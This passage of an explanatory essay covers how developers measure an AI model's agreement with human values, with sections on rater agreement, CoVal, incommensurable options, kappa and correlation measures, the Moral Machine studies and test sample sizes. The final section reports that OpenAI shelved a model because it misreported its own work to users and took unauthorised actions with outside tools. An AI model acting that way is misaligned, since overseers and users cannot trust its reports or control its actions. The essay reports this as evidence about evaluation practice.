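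Whitfill and Slocum's raters had an easier task, since they priced improvements to answers they had just read. The evidence is more worrying where degree matters most. A developer deciding how much weight to give a rare error that could hurt thousands of people faces a question much like the one about the birds. A simple check would be to ask some raters about an error that harms ten people and others about one that harms 1,000, and see whether the sums differ.

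Rankings have an advantage here, because people can be sure which of two outcomes is better while having little idea how much better it is. If the researchers had offered each person a direct choice between saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000, nearly everyone would presumably have chosen to save 200,000.

### How agreement between raters limits the score

When raters disagree, even a perfect model of their values can't predict every choice. Whitfill and Slocum's raters agreed with each other about 67 per cent of the time. If every comparison divided raters in the same proportions, about 79 per cent sided with the majority each time, because two raters agree when both are in the majority or both in the minority, and 0.79² + 0.21² is about 0.67. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match an individual rater about 79 per cent of the time, and no model could do better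 without knowing who the rater was.

The ceiling on how often a model can match individual raters may be lower than 79 per cent. If raters were unanimous on 34 per cent of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest, two raters would still agree 67 per cent of the time, but even the best possible model would match a rater only 67 per cent of the time. A model that scores 67 per cent could therefore be at its ceiling or 12 points below it. The developer can tell which only by collecting several judgements on each comparison.

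The same reasoning applies to one person asked twice. In the experiment with the bars, where the questions had correct answers, Xing's estimates imply that the least sensitive participant, faced twice with the smallest difference, would give the same answer only about 52 per cent of the time, and the most sensitive about 88 per cent. Whether people repeat their choices also helps to explain why they disagree with others. Raters who contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other may share the same values but apply them inconsistently, while raters who are consistent but disagree probably want different things.

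If people want different things, their pooled choices may not fit any single scale. Xing tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. On a single scale, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the results did not add up in this way, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. A discrepancy that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times.

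No single scale therefore fit the votes exactly, but one was a very good approximation, losing only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The votes came from many people asking about different things, so the discrepancy needn't mean that any one person's values are inconsistent. The discrepancy also weakened when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side. Ties made up 31 per cent of the original votes, which suggests that people often had no preference they were willing to state.

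### Asking for reasons and weights

Choices and sums of money don't show why people prefer one answer to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to collect those reasons. About 1,000 people from 19 countries considered requests on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Each participant ranked four answers to a request, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

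After removing unusable entries, OpenAI had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria, which it released in two forms. The full version keeps all the criteria, including conflicting ones. For example, on a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, under one criterion the model should leave out religious commentary, and under another it should explain the Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each request, chosen so that a single answer can satisfy them all.

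The full version uses degree directly. Each criterion that an answer meets adds its average rating, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. The core version counts how many of its criteria the answer meets, without weighting them.

To test the scores on new answers, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Each person ranked three answers for each of up to 20 requests, from a set of 140.

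| Test on new answers | Full version | Core version |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring answer was the one an individual preferred | A little over 60% | A little over 60% |
| Pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking | 75% | 76% |

The same scores match the crowd's average judgement much more closely than they match individual judgements, because averaging removes some of the disagreement that limits how well they can match individuals. People were also more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer when the gap between the two scores was wider, so the scores contain some information about degree.

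The core version, which uses no weights, did as well as the full one, and the two put about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order. This suggests that people's ratings are more useful for identifying what matters than for measuring exactly how much. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the test measured only order, which small differences in weight would rarely change. OpenAI also had a language model rewrite one of the three answers to meet more of the criteria, which may have inflated the scores. On the four original answers to each request, agreement with the crowd was only 61 per cent for the full version and 58 per cent for the core, although Hitzig and colleagues warn that these answers aren't directly comparable with the set of three.

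They also say that a low score doesn't always come from a flaw in the model. When people hold irreconcilable views about what makes an answer good, there may be no single stable judgement to predict.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A person who can't say how two options compare may be uncertain about values she really has, but some philosophers think that there is sometimes nothing to be uncertain about. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

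The usual test of whether a value judgement is precise is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law and one in music, and neither seems better to her. If the two were equally good, an extra $500 a year would make law the better choice. But even with the extra money, and after thinking carefully, she might still have no preference. No assignment of a single number to each career can represent this, because if law and music were both worth 70, any improvement to law would make it worth more than music.

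Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options can still be compared, and calls them *on a par*. One of her arguments compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, then Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative.

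A critic can object that this resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. John Broome and others instead explain these cases by vagueness, so that "better than", like "tall", has no sharp boundary. On another view, one career is better but the woman doesn't know which. An exact value would then exist, and more information might settle the matter.

If Raz or Chang is right about a person choosing between two careers, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that she can compare any two gambles. Her careers would also have no place in a complete ranking, so the objection counts against full ordering agreement as well as a match in degree. Verdict agreement is less affected, since she can find both careers acceptable without comparing them.

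One reply is to replace the single number with a range. The developer keeps several scales, all consistent with what the person thinks, and treats one option as better than another only if every scale ranks it higher.

| Option | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 65 | 70 |
| Law | 72 | 60 |
| Law with $500 more a year | 73 | 61 |
| Law with a much higher salary | 87 | 75 |

Law is better on one scale and music on the other. An extra $500 doesn't change that, but a much higher salary makes law better on both. Single numbers couldn't represent this pattern.

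Ranges also make an approximate match easier to achieve. Suppose the manager with the old software can only place its value between 60 and 80. She clearly wants the new version when its chance of success is above 80 per cent, clearly doesn't when it is below 60 per cent, and could accept either choice in between. An agent that values the old software at 65 will never do anything she definitely opposes, and reducing its error to one point wouldn't benefit her. If she cares about being consulted, the agent could ask her when the chance is between 60 and 80 per cent.

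An agent that treats every unsettled choice as a free choice can still go wrong over several steps. It might swap the better-paid law job for the music job, since neither is better, and then the music job for the ordinary law job for the same reason. The woman ends up $500 a year worse off, although no single swap was a mistake. The agent can avoid this by picking one scale from the range and sticking to it. With the first scale in the table, for example, it would have kept the better-paid law job. Sticking to one scale means acting on exact numbers, but nobody has to discover which scale is correct, because any scale within the range will do.

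The ends of the range may be just as hard to specify as a single value. Someone who can't say whether B is worth 60 or 80 may not know whether 57 is also acceptable. Mistakes at the ends do little harm, though. If the manager's range really starts at 60 and the agent uses 57, it will choose wrongly only when the chance of success is between 57 and 60 per cent. She then loses at most 3 points, measured by the lowest value she would accept for the old software.

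## How each standard is tested and how current models score

Developers need tests that can show when a model falls short of their chosen standard of agreement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that assess the ethical competence of language models and say that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. What counts as a match depends on the measure, so a model can score almost perfectly on one and badly on another.

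### Matching the measure to the standard

The simplest measure of verdict agreement is *accuracy*, the share of cases in which the model and people give the same verdict. It misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people find 90 of 100 actions acceptable. A model that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate, although it never recognises a wrong. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

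kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. For the model that accepts everything, it is 90 per cent, so kappa is 0. A second model might accept 90 actions, the same number as people do, and agree with them on 86 of the acceptable actions and six of the unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 92 per cent, chance agreement is 82 per cent, and kappa is 0.56. This model is only two points more accurate than the first, but it has some ability to tell right from wrong, and the first has none.

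When verdicts are graded, a *weighted* kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) used it to check the researchers' own labels for the intensity of 229 good and bad acts. The labels matched the median person's on 90.4 per cent of the acts and differed by more than one level on only one act, giving a weighted kappa of 0.97.

Researchers usually measure agreement in ordering with pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the model ranks as people do, and rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For a match in degree, they often report the ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the model's ratings and people's ratings fit a straight line, or the mean error, which is the average distance between the two sets of ratings.

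Suppose people rate five actions at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and three models rate the same actions.

| Model's ratings | Rank correlation | Correlation | Mean error | Mean error after the best change of zero and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 4, 6.5, 7 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first model puts the five actions in exactly the right order, and its ratings correlate almost perfectly with people's, but they are off by a point on average. People put equal steps between the actions, while the model's steps are 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5. The correlation can therefore be 0.97 even when the model makes one gap five times as wide as another that people judge to be the same size.

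Mean error can mislead too. The second model is also off by a point on average, but only because it adds a point to every rating, so it matches people exactly in degree. The third has the smallest mean error but is the only one that ranks a pair wrongly. A developer who wants a match in degree should adjust for differences in zero point and unit before measuring the error, unless the raw numbers matter for something else, such as a fixed cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable.

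*Calibration* is a test for models that predict choices. If a reward model's scores imply a 73 per cent chance that people will prefer the first answer, people should prefer it in about 73 of every 100 such pairs. A model can rank every pair correctly and still fail this test by being far too confident. Calibration tests degree, meaning how much better one answer is than the other, only as far as choice rates reveal it, and they reveal little once nearly everyone prefers the same answer.

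Testing a system that collects rewards over many steps requires comparing whole reward functions. The measures EPIC and STARC first remove differences that cannot affect the best policy, such as the choice of unit and bonuses like those in the charger example. EPIC then converts the correlation *r* between what remains into a distance, √((1 − *r*)/2), which is 0 for an exact match in degree and 1 for an exact reversal. A correlation of 0.97 gives a distance of about 0.12. STARC's distances provably set upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret. Both measures require the true reward function, which nobody has for a human being, so they are most useful in simulations.

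Regret is the most direct test of consequences. It is the only one of these measures that accounts for how hard the system searches, but it too requires the true values or a stand-in for them, such as Gao and colleagues' "gold" reward model.

### Agreement in moral ratings

Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, resemble the first model in the table. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research led by Matthew Grizzard that compared the models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

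Those gaps don't by themselves establish a mismatch in degree. A model that stretched the human scale by a fifth and moved every rating up slightly would rate good and neutral actions higher and bad ones lower than people do, but would keep the differences between actions in proportion. Grizzard also found stronger evidence of a mismatch: the models used little of the rating scale, and a model that gives many different actions the same few ratings loses the differences people see between them.

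Agreement can also depend on how a scenario is worded. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded a set of moral scenarios that people and language models had rated almost identically in earlier research. The correlation between people's and models' ratings was considerably weaker for the reworded scenarios. People's ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at only 0.54, while those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated much more strongly. The models largely kept their original ratings where people changed theirs, so near-perfect agreement on the original wording was a poor guide to agreement on the new one.

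Some models' moral ratings also vary with features that have nothing to do with morality. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested models on 68 sentences that varied in both morality and grammar. In several open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, worse grammar predicted worse moral ratings. The paper did not find this in the closed models it tested. One version of Google's Gemma model also mixed morality into its grammar ratings, which correlated at 0.48 with people's grammar ratings and 0.37 with their moral ratings. A test using only well-written sentences could not have detected either fault.

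A high rank correlation is weak evidence of agreement when there are few things to rank. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how five models and people judged someone who had either said nothing about wrongdoing, reported it internally, reported it externally or made it public. These four cases have only 24 possible orders, so a model that ranked them at random would match people's ranking perfectly about 4 per cent of the time.

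The two groups of people in the study also disagreed about how far the person acted out of concern for others. One group gave the highest average rating to external reporting (3.53) and the other to internal reporting (3.42), so no model could match both orders. The researchers therefore relied on absolute levels and on the differences between situations instead of on correlations. As their title says, judgements that looked human concealed different views about motives. That could matter in a new case where motive is the main issue.

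Combining acts is one way to test for degree without asking for numbers. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* asked ten models to judge people described by two acts each. The researchers scored the single acts, then chose pairs of people whose totals were nearly equal. One person had two minor virtues, and the other had an extreme virtue and a minor vice. All ten models favoured the second person, so adding up the scores for single acts did not predict their judgements of combinations. The researchers also gave such pairs to human participants. This tests whether people and models weigh a large good against a small bad in the same way, which a ranking of single acts can't show.

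### The Moral Machine studies

The best-known comparisons of how strongly people and language models hold their moral preferences use the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the participant chooses which of two groups it will kill. The experiment collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The cases vary nine factors, including the age, sex and number of the people at risk. For each factor, researchers calculate the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), or how much changing that factor shifts the probability of a choice, with the others held fixed. If participants spare humans 80 per cent of the time and pets 20 per cent of the time when they must choose between them, the AMCE for species is 0.6. An AMCE of 0 means the factor makes no difference, and a negative one means the preference is reversed. To compare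 a model with people, researchers square the nine differences between the model's AMCEs and the human ones, add them up and take the square root, which gives a distance of 0 for an exact match.

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on up to 50,000 of these dilemmas. Most of the models preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones, as people do. But the models' preferences differed in strength from people's, and Takemoto suggested that the models might make more "uncompromising" decisions. GPT-4, for example, had stronger preferences than the human participants for humans, larger groups and people who obeyed the law.

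PaLM 2 was an exception and slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When asked to explain such choices, it frequently answered, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." This looks more like a mistake about the numbers than a different view of what matters, and the AMCE cannot distinguish the two.

In a much larger study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 models. They found that some overshot the human effects by about 0.3 or more, including the GPT-4 family on several factors.

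| Preference | People | GPT-4 family |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

These six differences alone produce a distance of about 0.78. Yet GPT-4 was among the closest models to people, with distances between 0.6 and 0.8 across its versions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 0.7 to 0.8, and two small Gemma 2 models scored about 2.0.

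Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer to human judgements. The distance for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 0.8, and it doubled to 1.6 in version 3.1. For Gemma's two-billion-parameter model, it rose from 1.1 to 1.2 to 2.0 over successive versions. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, it fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, then rose to 1.0.

Size was a better guide. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. If *D* is the distance from people and *S* is the number of parameters, the best-fitting curve was

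*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model with ten times as many parameters is therefore about 21 per cent closer to people. If the trend held, halving the distance would take roughly 1,000 times as many parameters, because 1,000^(−0.10) is about 0.5. For the largest models in the study, that would mean about a quadrillion parameters.

The estimate is rough because size explained only half of the variation (an R² of 0.50) and the sizes of the proprietary models were estimates. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between model families, gave an exponent of −0.12, which means that halving the distance would take about 320 times as many parameters. About 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the data provide little evidence about whether training methods are improving over time.

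Models that reason at length before answering came closer to people's judgements, especially when the models were small. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning cuts the distance by about 30 per cent in a model with one billion parameters, by about 9 per cent in one with 100 billion, and hardly at all in one with 500 billion. Improving a small model through reasoning takes much less compute than adding parameters, but it isn't an obvious way to reach an exact match.

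Takemoto also cautions that nobody has established how a given reduction in distance affects the quality of real decisions. The human figures come mostly from participants in Western countries, so a model could match them more closely while agreeing less with people elsewhere.

### Does the Moral Machine measure degree?

The AMCE compares one model's choice rates with those of a crowd. This makes it a doubtful measure of degree, because a model that consistently sides with the majority will look extreme.

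Suppose 80 people in a crowd of 100 always spare humans over pets, and the other 20 always spare the pets, so the crowd's AMCE is 0.6. A model that always spares humans has an AMCE of 1, so it appears to hold the preference too strongly by 0.4, even though each of the 80 people in the majority makes the same choices and also has an AMCE of 1.

In a different crowd, each of the 100 people might spare humans 80 per cent of the time. The crowd's AMCE is again 0.6, but now the model is less compromising than anyone in it. The pooled figures are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true. It would be fairer to compare the model's distance from the crowd with a typical individual's. If most people are 0.7 away from the crowd's average, a model that is 0.7 away is not unusually extreme.

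The way a model produces its answers adds to the problem. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models on similar dilemmas in 107 languages, using a setting that makes a model always give its most probable answer. A model that puts an 80 per cent probability on sparing the humans in every case will therefore spare them every time. If people spare the humans 80 per cent of the time, the model will appear to favour humans more than people do, even though its probabilities match their rate exactly.

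Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini's choices were the furthest from people's, mainly because it tended to "binarize", choosing the same way nearly every time. They regard this as a failure to capture the variety of human judgement. That complaint is reasonable if the model is supposed to represent a population, but weaker if it has to make a decision. Few people would want a car to spare pets rather than people in one accident out of five to reflect a minority's views.

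Siding with the majority can't explain all of the results, though, because it can only strengthen a preference the crowd already has. Claude 3 Opus preferred to save less fit people (−0.5, compared with 0.2 for the crowd) and people of lower status (−0.3, compared with 0.3). GPT-4o favoured the young less than people did (0.2, compared with 0.5). Claude's two reversals are disagreements about which group to save, so they count against agreement in ordering as well as in degree. The preferences that were stronger than the crowd's, which led Takemoto to call the models uncompromising, are much weaker evidence of disagreement.

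Even a fair comparison of choice rates couldn't distinguish someone who values a human life slightly more than a pet's from someone who values it a million times more, since both would always save one human over one pet. A researcher would have to increase the number of pets at risk until each person switched to saving the pets. Asking people and models the same series of questions would give points of indifference to compare, like the odds at which the manager would accept new software.

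A model's answers can also change with the wording or language of a dilemma. Jin and colleagues paraphrased their dilemmas in five ways for two Llama 3 models, and at least four of the five versions produced the same answer in 75.9 per cent of cases. Llama 3.1 70B, the most closely aligned model, had a misalignment score of 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, on a scale from 0 to 2.45.

### Values or surface features

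The measures so far show how well a model agrees with people on the cases tested, but not why it agrees. If people who prefer cautious advice also prefer formal language, a model could predict their choices perfectly from formality alone.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, separated values from style. They showed a model a series of choices by one user between two AI assistants. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that promoted justice and wrote informally. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the styles were swapped, so that the assistant that avoided harm wrote informally. If the model predicted that the user would still choose that assistant, it was following the value rather than the style.

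Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the predictions followed the value only 30 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, and every model scored below that. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, and seeing 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference. The rate was 51 per cent for tradition but much lower for fidelity and self-improvement.

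The low rate doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because the examples fitted a taste for formal language exactly as well as a concern about harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value isn't always the more reasonable guess, and they describe their perfect pairing of value and style as a worst case. In ordinary data, some formal assistants would be harmful and some informal ones safe, which would help a model to separate the two. People predicted the user's choice correctly in 91 per cent of trials, but this isn't a fair comparison because the researchers had told them which value the user preferred.

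More worryingly, the rate rose only to 33 per cent when the researchers explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to struggle to work out a value from examples, which value learning requires. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

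A developer could not have found this problem by requiring greater precision on the original cases, because style and value varied together there. As long as they did, a model that followed only the style would have had perfect accuracy and ranking, and even the gaps between its scores would have been in the right proportion.

### Reward models that still disfavour what people favour

Reward models can also disagree with people on the data they were trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small public reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. On 26 per cent of those pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected.

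Training on this dataset raised the model's agreement with people from 57 to 74 per cent of the pairs. It corrected the model on 26 per cent of the pairs but made it wrong on 8 per cent that the earlier version had got right. Both versions were wrong on another 18 per cent.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same answers. It agreed with people on 86 per cent of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but only 34 per cent of those both got wrong. Many of the "errors" may therefore be pairs where the human label was careless or ambiguous, and disagreement between raters would keep even a perfect model below 100 per cent. Alternatively, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may misjudge helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way. Telling these explanations apart would require new human judgements of those pairs.

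The reward model had learned to favour harmless text on average, though it still preferred the wrong answer in many individual pairs. With other features held equal, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Before training on this dataset, it had scored harmless text 0.85 points lower. Rewriting answers to sound more positive also made the model more likely to disagree with people.

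A pairwise accuracy of 74 per cent doesn't show whether the pairs a model got wrong were nearly tied or included dangerous advice. To find out, a developer would need a measure of the stakes, such as Whitfill and Slocum's sums of money.

### What a clean test record proves

If a model passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999^3000) of passing them all. In general, *n* tests without a failure put the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. One failure in 3,000 tests raises that limit to about 0.16 per cent.

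A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be acceptable for typing errors but not for dangerous advice. A chatbot that fails in 1,000 of its million daily conversations could still pass all 3,000 tests. To show that it fails less than once in a million conversations, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the towel-folding robot's chance of a disastrous decision is no more than one in 100 million each second, a tester would have to run it for nine and a half years without incident.

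The same sample is much more informative about averages. If a reward model ranks 74 per cent of 3,000 randomly chosen pairs correctly, its true accuracy on such pairs is probably within 1.6 percentage points of that figure. Testing on a sample therefore suits a developer who can tolerate occasional errors, but not one who needs a limit on the error at every outcome.

These calculations also assume that the tests are independent. Jin and colleagues' dataset contains 98,440 dilemmas, made by translating 460 originals into 107 languages and presenting each translation in two orders. This is a good way to study the effect of language, but the dataset is closer to 460 tests than to 98,440 as evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar moral problems.

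The 3/*n* rule's most important assumption is that the tests are a fair sample of the cases the system will encounter. Jailbreaks and hard optimisation both break this assumption because they select for cases where a model fails. Testers can partly compensate by deliberately looking for failures, but the rule doesn't apply to cases chosen that way.

### What developers test before release

A recent decision by OpenAI gives some idea of the standard that developers apply in practice. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had planned to release the model in October.

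The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It would also continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

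Both faults are failures of verdict agreement. A tester can check from a record of the model's actions whether it stayed within its instructions and described its work truthfully. Testers can then rank two models by how often they fail, and OpenAI would not release a model that ranked below its predecessor on these points. None of this requires the model's values to match people's in degree.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but took more unauthorised actions. Whether the improvement made up for those actions depended on how bad each kind of failure was compared with the other. Rankings on the separate tests could not settle this, so people at OpenAI made that judgement themselves.

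The bar also depends on who will use the model. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Mint notes that many of the publicly known security incidents involving AI agents came from internal OpenAI models the company never intended to release, so a test applied only at release would not have prevented them.
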